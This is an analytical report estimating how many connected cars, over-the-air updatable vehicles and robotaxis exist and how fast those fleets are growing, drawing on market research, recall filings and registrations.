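# Size and projected growth of remotely controllable vehicle, drone and robot fleets

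## What counts as remotely controllable, and how fleets are counted

A machine is remotely controllable if someone can change its behaviour through a network, by sending it new software or a command, or by operating it from a distance. Most new cars fit this description to some degree, as do robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers), many drones, and a growing range of delivery vehicles and robots. Manufacturers built the network links for everyday purposes, such as mending faults without a visit to the workshop or calling for help after a crash. The links also let an operator, meaning the company that can send software or commands to a whole fleet, alter many machines at once. This raises the questions of which machines take commands through a network, how many exist, and whether there could be enough to threaten whole populations, meaning death or lasting incapacity for a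 sizeable share of a country's or the world's people.

Fleet counts range from thousands to hundreds of millions, depending on what counts as remotely controllable. The market-research firm Berg Insight put the number of connected cars (cars with a factory-fitted mobile data link to their maker) at 338.0 million worldwide at the end of 2025, according to figures carried by the trade publication I-Connect007 in 2026. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 4,488 driverless cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took that to be its entire fleet. By these figures, there are about 75,000 connected cars for every recalled Waymo car.

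### Four degrees of remote control

Both groups of cars are remotely controllable, but an operator can do very different things with them. A rough scale has four degrees:

1. The machine only reports data. A motor insurer's plug-in box records how a car's owner drives and sends the record back.
2. The machine accepts software updates. A parked car downloads a new version of its navigation software overnight, which is an over-the-air update.
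3. The machine accepts commands, such as lock or stop. An owner who has walked off and left the car open locks it from a phone.
4. The machine moves with no person in charge. A robotaxi pulls up with nobody in the driving seat and nobody beside it who is responsible for driving.

A machine that only reports data is not strictly remotely controllable, since nothing sent to it over the network changes what it does. It belongs on the scale because many counts of "connected" machines don't distinguish links that send data out from links that bring instructions in. Insurers' boxes are one of the easier cases, because Berg Insight's *Aftermarket Car Telematics 6th Edition* treats devices that other companies retrofit to cars as a separate market from the links that carmakers install, so the boxes should not inflate the connected-car total.

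One machine can have several of these properties, and driverless cars usually do. For example, Waymo filed two recalls with the US road-safety regulator on the same day in November. One concerned cars that might not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed with new software before it filed the notice. The other concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that Waymo had no full remedy for this problem and had temporarily stopped freeway trips nationwide. Through a few decisions, the company changed how several thousand cars behave, with no owner or driver involved.

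An ordinary connected car, by contrast, mostly stays where its driver parked it until the driver returns. When assessing harm to large numbers of people, there is therefore a big difference between vehicles that only accept updates and vehicles that can move with no person in charge. Separate totals for the two groups would be useful, but published statistics rarely include them.

### What the usual statistics cover

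Berg Insight's widely quoted connected-car series uses a broad definition. Its report *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market 10th Edition* counts any automatic system for passenger cars that "incorporates some form of cellular communications". The services covered include emergency calls, fault diagnosis, over-the-air updates, music streaming, and remote locking and cabin heating. A car that can only place an emergency call over the network counts the same as one whose maker can rewrite much of its software.

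The emergency-call group is sizeable. European rules require new cars to carry eCall, a system that phones the emergency services after a serious crash. According to Berg Insight's *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market* (2026), these rules helped make a data link standard in every new car sold in the region in 2025. CENS's *Total Shipments of Embedded Auto OEM Telematics Systems to Reach 8.4 M*, an article on Berg Insight's figures for 2013, gave a projection of 158.9 million connected cars in 2020, of which only about 112 million would use anything beyond safety services. That leaves some 47 million cars, or three in ten, with little more than an emergency line. Because the forecast was made years in advance, this proportion is only a rough indication, and it doesn't show the mix in 2026.

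Connected-car statistics include less data on highly automated cars. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). A car can drive without a human standing by only at levels 4 and 5. The list of charts for Berg Insight's *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market* includes one chart of shipments by automation level, which stops at level 3.

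Robot statistics do not cover all the vehicles that car statistics leave out. Their main source is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that surveys manufacturers every year. Its volume on service robots, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), excludes all military machines, drones (with rare exceptions), and self-driving passenger vehicles, which the IFR regards as part of the car industry. The IFR classes a warehouse vehicle that follows markers on the floor as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, because it cannot choose its own path. When a manufacturer mounts an arm on a wheeled base, the IFR counts the machine twice, with the arm in the industrial-robot total and the base in the service-robot total. To protect companies' secrets, the IFR also withholds any figure that rests on fewer than four observations, so a new kind of machine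 with two or three makers may have no published figure.

As a result, neither set of statistics has properly covered robotaxis, and good public counts of them are very recent. A new Texas law requires driverless-vehicle companies to register with the state's motor-vehicle department, which led to a public tracking tool. *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026), a Serbian news item from June, described the tool as the public's first accurate and easily accessible count of such vehicles in the state. It showed 577 vehicles for Waymo and 317 for Avride, a smaller rival.

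### Five ways of counting a fleet

A reported fleet size may be the number of machines shipped, installed, registered, recalled or in service. These counts can differ by a factor of two or more for the same machines in the same month.

Shipments are machines delivered to buyers in a given period. They are the most common measure because manufacturers know the figure well, but they do not show how many earlier machines still work. A smaller problem is that shipments do not exactly match new installations. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's volume on industrial robots, explains that the federation would prefer to count robots when customers install them but accepts shipment data as a compromise. A robot shipped in December may sit in a warehouse, or with the firm fitting it into a production line, until the following year. A reseller may also export a robot without the maker's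 knowledge, so it is counted in the wrong country.

The installed base, meaning the machines still in use at a given date, is closer to what readers usually want, but it is almost always calculated. For every country except Japan, whose national association supplies its own number, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations and assumes that every older robot has been scrapped. Müller acknowledges that this assumption is weak. A pilot study in 2000 pointed to a working life nearer 15 years, while today's cheap robots may last less than five, and he considers a full observation of robots in use infeasible for the foreseeable future. If manufacturers install 1,000 robots every year, the installed base is 12,000 with a 12-year life, 15,000 with a 15-year life and 5,000 with a five-year life.

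Registration counts don't show how many vehicles are in service, although they seem firmer because a public authority keeps them. Texas registrations of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car that the company built for driverless service, stood at 573 from late October 2026 until 17 November, when Tesla registered 200 more at once. That brought Tesla's registered driverless fleet in the state to 1,507, ahead of Waymo's 1,321, the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The article cautions that a registration does not show where a car operates or whether it has begun carrying passengers. At that point, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin.

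By 29 November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, after registering 285 in a single day. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, compared this total with the 518 individual cars that volunteer riders had seen on the road and logged on a small site. Riders can log only the cars they happen to see, so 518 is a minimum, and the number on the road was presumably between the two figures. A state register also leaves out cars in other states. Waymo's 1,321 cars in Texas were less than a third of the 4,488 in its recalls.

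Recall notices are a useful source for the size of driverless fleets, because a company must tell the regulator how many vehicles have the fault. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, covered the two filings on 21 November, and any fleet size that a newspaper quotes for Waymo around that time may well come from them. However, a recall counts only the vehicles with the fault. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, specifies that the hand-signal recall applied to cars running software older than the update of 17 September 2026. The total of 4,488 would therefore leave out cars that joined the fleet later with newer software, but include cars that spent the autumn in a depot. Both notices apparently cover the same cars, so adding them together would count each car twice and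 give 8,976.

The number of vehicles in service, meaning those working on a given day, would be the best measure of what an operator has in motion, but it is also the hardest to get. Companies know it to the minute but have commercial reasons to keep it vague, and it changes with the time of day, the weather and regulators' decisions. California's freeway ban, for example, reduced what Waymo's vehicles could do without changing how many existed.

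### The stock equation

Shipments and installed base have a simple relation, which serves as a check on both:

*installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − machines retired or disconnected this year*

Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) gives 286.6 million connected cars at the end of 2024. Carmakers shipped another 72.6 million in 2025. If every car had stayed connected, the total would have reached 359.2 million. Berg Insight's figure for the end of 2025 is 338.0 million, so about 21 million cars left the count during the year.

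The unit changed between the two reports. The 2025 report counts "subscribers" to services that use a built-in link. The 2026 report uses the term "active installed base", and elsewhere refers to active SIM cards, the chips that identify a car to a mobile network. Some of the 21 million could be due to the new wording. Earlier editions make it possible to test this, since Berg Insight's *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market 8th edition* and *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market 9th Edition* both counted subscribers.

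| Year | Connected cars at start (millions) | Shipments (millions) | Connected cars at end (millions) | Left the count (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 202.3 | 59.3 | 239.7 | 21.9 |
| 2024 | 239.7 | 64.5 | 286.6 | 17.6 |
| 2025 | 286.6 | 72.6 | 338.0 | 21.2 |

The 2025 result is within the range of the previous two years, so the change of wording probably made little difference. The last column is still somewhat uncertain because it is a remainder, so any error in the other three columns affects it. If the 338.0 million figure were 2 percent too low, correcting it would lower the 2025 departures figure by about a third.

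Nearly 61 million cars left the count over the three years. Scrapping alone can hardly explain this, because connected cars are young. Only 16.6 million had a subscription in 2013, by the figures in CENS. Even if all of those had survived until 2023 and then been scrapped, about 44 million departures would remain, nearly all of them cars no more than about 12 years old. Many cars of that age are still on the road, so a good share of the departures are probably cars that people still drive but whose subscriptions lapsed or whose connections stopped working. The statistics do not show whether a maker could reach such a car again.

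### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasts usually come as a compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly percentage that would carry a fleet from its starting size to its final size. One divides the final number by the starting number, takes the root for the number of years, and subtracts one. Berg Insight expects 583.1 million connected cars at the end of 2030, so over five years:

*(583.1 ÷ 338.0)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.115, or 11.5 percent a year*

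The doubling time is how long a fleet would take to double at that pace. It equals the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate, here log 2 ÷ log 1.115, or about 6.4 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a quick approximation, here 6.1 years.

A compound growth rate describes only the two end points, and growth between them can be uneven. The connected-car total grew by 18 percent in 2025, so a forecast averaging 11.5 percent implies a slowdown. The stock equation gives a reason to expect one. Shipments of connected cars are already close to total new car sales and cannot rise much further, while the installed base gets larger every year, so the same addition is a smaller percentage of it. When a fleet is very small, its growth rate is useless for projection. The 285 Cybercabs that Tesla registered on 26 November raised its Texas total by about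 35 percent in a day.

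## Connected cars that take updates over the air

Roughly one car in five worldwide has a mobile data link from the factory, but three research firms disagree about the exact number and even more about its growth. Berg Insight's figures are the lowest. Rethink Research (2025) forecast that the total would more than double between 2024 and 2030. Transforma Insights' *Global connected vehicles to hit 2.1 billion by 2035* (2026) has the largest figures, but it covers more than cars.

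| Publisher | What it counts | Starting count (millions) | Forecast (millions) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-Connect007, carrying Berg Insight | Cars with an active built-in link | 338.0 (end of 2025) | 583.1 (end of 2030) | 11.5% |
| Rethink Research | Cars with a built-in link, active or not | 362.4 (2024) | 841.2 (2030) | 15.1% |
| Transforma Insights | Vehicles with factory-fitted connectivity, including through the driver's phone | 876 (end of 2025) | 2,100 (end of 2035) | 9.1% |

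### Why the world counts differ

In 2024, the only year for which both firms give a figure, Berg Insight counted 286.6 million subscribers and Rethink counted 362.4 million cars. Cars without an active subscription probably explain most of the 76 million gap. Rethink counts every car with a built-in mobile module, and it acknowledges in its release, carried in full by Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast*, that many of these cars have no active subscription. Mobile operators sell data to carmakers at a large discount, and carmakers often pass it on to buyers as a first-year promotion. Owners then have to renew, and many evidently do not.

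A dormant car still has the hardware, so someone could reconnect it. Rethink expects mobile operators to get better at reconnecting second-hand cars. Carmakers also have a reason to keep cars connected. They increasingly offer core services free for long periods, partly to collect data from as many cars as possible, according to Martin Cederqvist, a senior analyst at Berg Insight quoted by I-Connect007. Berg Insight's total is the better guide to how many cars carmakers can reach today, while Rethink's is closer to the number they could reach if every connection worked.

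Rethink's forecast of 841.2 million connected cars in 2030 is harder to accept. It implies an increase of 479 million from 2024, or about 80 million a year. Rethink's count rose by only about 42 million a year between 2022 and 2024, based on the 2022 figure of 279.3 million from an earlier edition covered in Computer Weekly's *5G drives connected car surge*. Berg Insight expects annual shipments of connected cars to grow from 72.6 million in 2025 to 82.6 million in 2030. If growth is linear, shipments over those six years will total about 466 million, which is less than the increase Rethink forecasts even if no connected cars are scrapped.

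Berg Insight's shipment figures could be too low, but only by a limited amount. It puts the connected share of new cars at 83 percent in 2025 and 91 percent in 2030, which implies total sales of about 87 million and 91 million cars. Even if every new car sold from 2025 to 2030 were connected, the total would be about 535 million, and Rethink's forecast would require fewer than 10 million connected cars a year to go out of use. Counterpoint Research is closer to Berg Insight. It expects sales of more than 500 million connected cars from 2024 to 2030, against about 530 million on Berg Insight's figures.

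Transforma Insights counts a broader group. About 45 percent of its 876 million vehicles connect only through the driver's phone, which leaves about 482 million with their own mobile link. This matters for remote control because a car that relies on a phone loses its connection when the driver walks away with it. The total also includes vehicles other than cars. Transforma does not list the vehicle types in its summary, but it attributes part of the growth in India and Southeast Asia to the popularity of two-wheelers. Its 2025 sales figure of 137 million is about 50 million higher than the number of new cars that Berg Insight's figures imply. By 2035 Transforma expects 63 percent of the 2.1 billion vehicles, or about 1.3 billion, to have their own mobile link.

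Some still larger figures measure different things. Analysys Mason's *Low margins on connected car services are forcing operators to innovate* forecasts more than a billion connected cars by 2030, but this is a cumulative total of cars shipped with a link or fitted with one later, so it includes cars that have since been scrapped. Arnott's *Connected cars will hit 2.5 billion connections in 2030* (2022) gives an older Transforma forecast that covers every kind of connected-car application, and one car can have several such connections, for example a factory link and an insurer's box.

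Berg Insight's series is the most useful of these for estimating how many cars a maker could reach, and its forecast is plausible. By the stock equation, 583.1 million cars in 2030 would mean that about 30 million a year leave the count, up from about 20 million a year from 2023 to 2025. That rise makes sense because the first large generations of connected cars will be getting old. The forecast has also been fairly stable. In July 2025 Berg Insight expected 528.1 million cars at the end of 2029, and its newer forecast gives about 522 million, assuming steady growth between its end points.

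### From a data link to updatable software

A carmaker that can exchange data with a car cannot necessarily change how it drives. S&P Global's *Automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates landscape* (2026) describes most vehicles as static once they leave the factory, apart from occasional updates to the maps, the entertainment system or the unit that handles the data link. Most other updates are installed at a workshop or by the owner from a USB stick. This description includes vehicles with no data link, so over-the-air updates are presumably more common in new connected cars. Even so, Berg Insight estimates that the average connected car used only 6.2 gigabytes of data in 2025, and that most used relatively little. It expects the average to reach 10.1 gigabytes in 2030, partly because of over-the-air updates.

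The number of cars that can update their entertainment software over the air must therefore be below 338 million, but neither Berg Insight's headline figures nor S&P's summary gives a total. Carmakers' own announcements provide a minimum for the number of cars that can update all their software this way.

The clearest figure comes from BMW Group's *10 million and counting*, an undated release apparently from autumn 2024. It reported that more than nine million BMW Group cars could receive over-the-air updates to "the entire vehicle software", and described them as the world's largest fleet of its kind. BMW had more than 22 million connected cars at the time, so about four in ten were fully updatable.

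Hyundai and Kia report subscribers to their connected services, which is a looser measure because a subscriber's car may accept remote commands and map updates without accepting new software for its brakes or steering. According to S&P Global's *Hyundai Motor, Kia crosses 10 million global connected-car subscribers*, the group passed 10 million in June 2023, up from five million in August 2021, and expected 20 million by the end of 2026. That target required about 2.9 million new subscribers a year, slightly more than the roughly 2.7 million the group had been adding.

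Tesla has built its cars around over-the-air updates for years, so its deliveries are a fair proxy for its updatable fleet. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives 9.7 million cumulative deliveries at the end of June 2026. The company delivered another 486,532 cars in the third quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an article from the Chinese company Tencent's technology channel. That brings the total to about 10.2 million cars, some of which have since been scrapped.

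BMW and Tesla together account for about 19 million cars whose entire software can be changed remotely, or about 6 percent of Berg Insight's total. The true number is certainly higher, because this sum leaves out every other maker, including all the Chinese ones. Greater China has more connected vehicles than any other region, according to Transforma, and Counterpoint expects every new car sold in China to be connected by 2028. Applying BMW's share of four in ten to all 338.0 million connected cars gives a rough upper estimate of about 140 million. BMW was ahead of most makers in 2024, which would make this estimate too high, but new cars have become more updatable since then, which would make it too low. The world total is probably in the tens of millions and could exceed 100 million.

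A smaller group of cars can steer and brake themselves while a driver watches. Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, follows a route through ordinary traffic, but the driver must pay attention and remains responsible. According to 苏, Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier and equal to about 17 percent of all the cars it had delivered. Tesla counts owners who bought the system outright as subscribers and excludes free trials.

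Not every owner of a car with the system pays for it. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* mentioned a US safety investigation in October 2025 that covered about three million FSD-equipped Teslas. Tesla had only 1.04 million active subscriptions worldwide at the time. The difference is presumably cars that could run the system but whose owners had not bought it. Other carmakers also sell systems that steer and brake under supervision, though many work only on motorways, so Tesla's numbers are a minimum for the world.

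### How many cars one update reaches

Recalls show roughly how many cars a single update can reach. In February 2024 Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States because the lettering on some warning lights was too small. A month earlier, Chinese regulators had announced a recall of about 1.6 million Teslas over the controls of their driver-assistance system. In both cases the remedy was an over-the-air update. Later recalls may have been larger.

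Other carmakers also have large numbers of cars running the same software. In August 2026, Mion (2026) reported in *Nearly 1M Chrysler, Jeep, Dodge and Ram vehicles recalled over camera glitch* that Stellantis was recalling almost a million vehicles across four brands worldwide because their radio software could prevent the rear-view camera's picture from appearing. The size of such a recall does not show how many vehicles a carmaker can repair remotely. S&P notes that a smaller share of the fleet gets an update when it requires a workshop visit or a USB stick.

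Over-the-air updates do not reach every car at once. BMW sends upgrades to the car, but the customer has to start the installation. In the five years after its first upgrade, BMW counted 10 million successful installations, while its fleet grew to nine million cars. That is just over one installation per car, although many of the cars were new and had had little time to receive any.

A maker with 10 million updatable cars cannot always change all of them with one piece of software, partly because cars with older computers may need a different version. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla began sending FSD v14 Lite, a reduced version of its supervised driving software, to US cars with its older computer. It extended this to South Korea in July. Cars with the newer computer run a different version.

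### An update that makes private cars driverless

Operators normally add driverless cars by building or buying them, which takes factories and money. The number could jump much faster if a maker sent out software that let privately owned cars drive without supervision, because cars already on the road would become driverless within weeks or months. Tesla has said it intends to do this and has given a date.

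Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors on a call in October 2026 that customers would get the software that runs the company's robotaxis. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) quotes his estimate of the timing as "somewhere around Q2 next year". Tesla plans to start with some customers around the middle of 2027 and extend the release gradually, according to *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (郭, 2026).

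The size of the jump depends mainly on which computer each car has. About four million cars have Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3 (also HW3 or AI3). WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) gives their years of sale as 2019 to 2024. The newer computer, AI4 (also Hardware 4), began to replace it in 2023. Tesla has delivered 10.2 million cars, which leaves at most 6.2 million with AI4. That remainder includes cars from before 2019 and cars that no longer exist, so probably between five and six million AI4 cars are in use.

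For years Tesla told buyers that their cars already had the hardware for full self-driving (FSD), a claim it advertised for every car it was making as early as 2016 (Electrek, 2026). In April 2026, chief executive Elon Musk gave up that claim for cars with Hardware 3, saying that the computer "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" (Tesla North, *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”*, 2026). The bottleneck was memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

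At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 had only about an eighth of AI4's effective bandwidth, although Tesla had designed it to have a third, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He blamed a fault in a part of the chip from an outside supplier he did not name. Tesla's published figures were 68 gigabytes per second for each Hardware 3 chip and 224 for AI4. An eighth of the AI4 figure is 28 gigabytes per second, about 40 percent of the published figure for Hardware 3.

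New software cannot repair a fault in a chip, so these four million cars would need a new computer to become driverless. In April Musk had offered owners who had bought FSD either a discount on a car with AI4 or a replacement computer. At the December meeting, according to WinFuture, Tesla announced the discount and a free transfer of the FSD package to a new car, but no replacement computers. An estimated 300,000 Hardware 3 owners had bought the package. Musk left open whether they would get the latest version of the supervised software.

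Subtracting those 300,000 from the 1.74 million active subscriptions leaves roughly 1.4 million AI4 cars whose owners already use supervised FSD. The figure would be somewhat lower if many Hardware 3 owners pay by the month. Tesla added about 260,000 subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would have about 2.2 million AI4 subscribers by the end of June 2027. An update that made all their cars driverless would add several hundred times as many driverless cars as Waymo recalled in November. If Tesla also included owners who do not subscribe, the number could reach five million or more.

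Growth is likely to be slower than these totals imply. By early December 2026, AI4 cars had FSD v15, the version Elluswamy had linked to unsupervised driving, but WinFuture noted that drivers still had to supervise it. Having the software is therefore not enough for unsupervised driving. According to 郭, Tesla must also ensure that customers' cars meet its own requirements for backup systems. The company has often missed its target dates too, most famously with Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis within about a year.

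There is also some doubt about whether AI4 is good enough. Electrek (2026) reported in April on a planned upgrade, AI4 Plus, which would increase the computer's memory from 32 to 64 gigabytes. It took the plan as a sign that Tesla's engineers found the existing memory tight, and suggested that the driving software could outgrow AI4 as it did Hardware 3. This is an inference from a product plan, and Tesla's robotaxi version of the Model Y already drives without supervision in several US cities. But if the inference is right, most of the five to six million cars would have to be excluded from the calculation.

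Regulators will also affect the pace, since Tesla needs approval in many places even for the supervised system. In Europe it got approval country by country during 2026, starting with the Netherlands. By October the system was available in nine EU countries and had more than 100,000 users there, many of them presumably in cars they already owned. Tesla was still seeking approval in China, and one of its executives called the process hard. A driverless version would probably spread similarly, with sudden increases in one country or state at a time.

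## Robotaxis

About 14,000 robotaxis existed worldwide in early December 2026, roughly one for every 24,000 connected cars. The real number could be between about 11,600 and 16,500, because some operators publish no current count and the others do not all count the same thing. Five companies run most of them: the American companies Waymo and Tesla, and the Chinese companies Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu, through its Apollo Go service. Waymo's fleet is the best documented because of its recalls.

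### Recall filings as a census of Waymo's fleet

In the United States, manufacturers file recall notices on a form called a Part 573 report. An ordinary carmaker's recall usually covers certain models from certain years, but Waymo's cars share their driving software, so a fault in it tends to affect all of them. Waymo owns every car and knows which software version each one runs, so it can count the affected cars directly. It excludes cars that cannot operate without a driver, so the number of cars in a software recall is usually the size of its driverless fleet.

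Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), submitted on 12 May 2025, covers 1,212 cars that were at risk of hitting chains and gates. The fault was in software older than a release of 7 November 2024, which Waymo had installed across the whole fleet by 26 December. The figure of 1,212 is therefore the size of the fleet in late 2024. From then until spring 2026, the fleet doubled about every ten months. Treating the figure as a count for May 2025 would give a doubling time of about seven months.

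Four more filings extend the series in both directions:

- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) followed a collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerned cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident in which an empty car drove into floodwater.
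- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dealt with cars entering construction zones on freeways.

| Report submitted | Cars | Date the count refers to | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | Early June 2024 | Fifth generation, able to drive driverless |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | November to December 2024 | Fifth generation, able to drive driverless |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Mid-November 2025 | Fifth generation, able to drive driverless |
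| May 2026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Fifth and sixth generations, able to drive driverless |
| July 2026 (amended) | 3,871 | 19 May 2026 | Fifth generation, able to drive driverless on freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mid-September to November 2026 | Fifth and sixth generations |

The July 2026 figure is a minimum because it leaves out sixth-generation cars and any car that could not use freeways without a driver. Waymo had at least 3,871 driverless cars in mid-May, 80 more than its entire fleet a month earlier.

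The date of the November figure is less certain. One of the two recalls covers cars with software from before 17 September, which would suggest a count from around then. The other followed a series of incidents in closed freeway lanes, the last on 9 November according to Rivers, so its count is probably from November. Both recalls give 4,488, so the later date seems more likely.

Leaving out the partial count, the growth of the fleet looks like this:

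| Period | Cars added per month | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to late 2024 | About 90 | About 7 months |
| Late 2024 to November 2025 | About 165 | About 8 to 9 months |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | About 140 | About 17 months |
| April 2026 to autumn 2026 | 100 to 140 | 20 to 29 months |

Waymo has added between 100 and 165 cars a month since late 2024, so its growth is closer to linear than exponential. The doubling time has more than doubled, mainly because the fleet is much larger. A change of model may have contributed to the recent slowdown, since new models often arrive slowly at first. According to IT之家, 874 of the 1,321 Waymo cars on the Texas register in mid-November were Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 were Ojais, a newer van built by the Chinese company Zeekr.

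City-level figures provide a rough check on the recall series. Waymo does not disclose the exact size of its local fleets, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces approximate numbers that Bloomberg compiled on 1 September 2026. They include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The listed minimums add up to 3,600, plus "dozens" in each of four other cities, and Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more. The recall series implies about 4,200 to 4,400 cars on that date. Herger's total is 10 to 14 percent lower, which is unsurprising because the city figures are mostly minimums and omit cars in places where Waymo had not yet opened a service.

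According to the filings, Waymo took 12 days to install new software on every driverless car in November 2025, when it deliberately went in stages, and 13 days in June 2026. BMW, by comparison, has to wait for each customer to start an installation. Restrictions can take effect faster than new software. On 20 April 2026, the day of the flood incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather-related controls so that all 3,791 cars would avoid higher-speed roads at risk of flooding.

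### Tesla's registrations and its cars in service

Tesla had registered about 1,841 driverless cars in Texas by late November 2026, though far fewer were probably carrying passengers. The total consists of 1,107 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys, with the Model Y figure taken from the most recent count, on 17 November.

Tesla can register cars well before it needs them. It registered 200 Cybercabs on 17 November while preparing to launch the model in Dallas, where a video showed more than 50 of them in a car park. Tesla's own statements also suggest that it has registered more cars than it operates. In October it said that more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). At the end of that month, 573 were registered, and Austin was the only city with a Cybercab service.

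Mileage also gives an indication of fleet size. According to Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, its Dallas fleet drove 608,130 miles (about 979,000 kilometres) without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026, more than its fleet in any other city except Austin. If the Dallas fleet drove the whole distance in the last three months of that period, it averaged about 10,900 kilometres a day, which 36 to 54 cars could cover at 200 to 300 kilometres each. There could have been more cars working shorter hours, since the Dallas Model Ys only began running around the clock without anyone in the driver's seat on 11 November. Even so, the distance is hard to reconcile with a fleet of many hundreds.

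Waymo's Texas registrations are also well above the number of its cars in service. According to the city figures for 1 September, Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and dozens in San Antonio, or roughly 500 in total. Eleven weeks later it had 1,321 cars registered in the state. The fleet may have grown quickly, but some of those cars were presumably in testing, awaiting a launch or working in another state.

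For Tesla, a reasonable minimum is the 518 cars that volunteer riders had logged by late November, and a reasonable maximum is the 1,841 registrations, though that excludes any robotaxis registered only in other states. The register may soon become harder to interpret, because Tesla plans to sell Cybercabs to private buyers, and Musk has said owners may be able to add their cars to the robotaxi service from December.

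### Pony.ai and WeRide

The two listed Chinese specialists publish fleet sizes with their quarterly results. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. It would need 732 more cars in three months to meet that target, an increase of 26 percent.

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October 2026, up 26 percent in three months, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At that pace the fleet would double in about nine months. About 600 of the robotaxis were in the Middle East, up from about 400 at the end of July. WeRide often quotes a larger total of about 4,100 vehicles, which also includes its driverless buses, street sweepers and other machines. *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives both numbers,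 and readers could easily mistake the larger one for the robotaxi fleet.

These counts are not directly comparable with Waymo's. 虎嗅's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cautions that operators define their fleets differently. Waymo counts only cars that can drive with nobody in them, while Pony.ai's single robotaxi fleet figure may include cars that still carry a safety operator. In Zagreb, for example, Pony.ai opened a ride-hailing service in April 2026 but began fully driverless trips only in September, and only for invited passengers. It was also still testing on Manchester's roads and had just started deploying cars in Hangzhou and Chongqing. The number of its cars that are driverless on a given day is therefore lower than 2,768, by an unknown amount.

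Ownership also varies: Waymo owns its whole fleet, but Pony.ai sells many of its cars to partners, who run the local service while Pony.ai supplies the driving system. WeRide has a similar arrangement abroad, where partners finance the cars and WeRide focuses on the technology and remote support. Both companies still count as operators of these cars, but dividing the roles this way creates a risk of double counting. Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber offer trips in other companies' robotaxis, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta, so any fleet total Uber announced would overlap with the counts given here.

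### An estimate for Apollo Go

Baidu's third-quarter announcement for 2026 gave the distance driven by its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, but not its fleet size. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reported that Apollo Go drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter and had reached 30 cities by October.

Dividing by the 92 days of the quarter gives about 370,000 kilometres a day. The number of cars then depends on how far each one drives:

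*cars = 370,000 ÷ kilometres per car per day*

Apollo Go would need about 1,230 cars if each drove 300 kilometres a day, and about 1,850 if each drove 200. These distances are assumptions, but they can be checked against WeRide's robotaxis in China, which complete an average of 21 orders a day. If Apollo Go's cars are equally busy, 200 to 300 kilometres a day means 10 to 14 kilometres per order, including the empty drive to each pick-up, which is plausible for a large city. Shorter trips are also possible. At 7 kilometres per order, each car would drive about 150 kilometres a day, and the fleet would be close to 2,500.

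Waymo's cars appear to be slightly less busy. Its half a million paid rides a week work out to about 16 to 18 per car per day, depending on whether the fleet is 4,488 cars or the rounder figure of 4,000 that the press used in October. If Apollo Go's cars carry as few passengers as Waymo's, each trip must be longer to cover the same daily distance.

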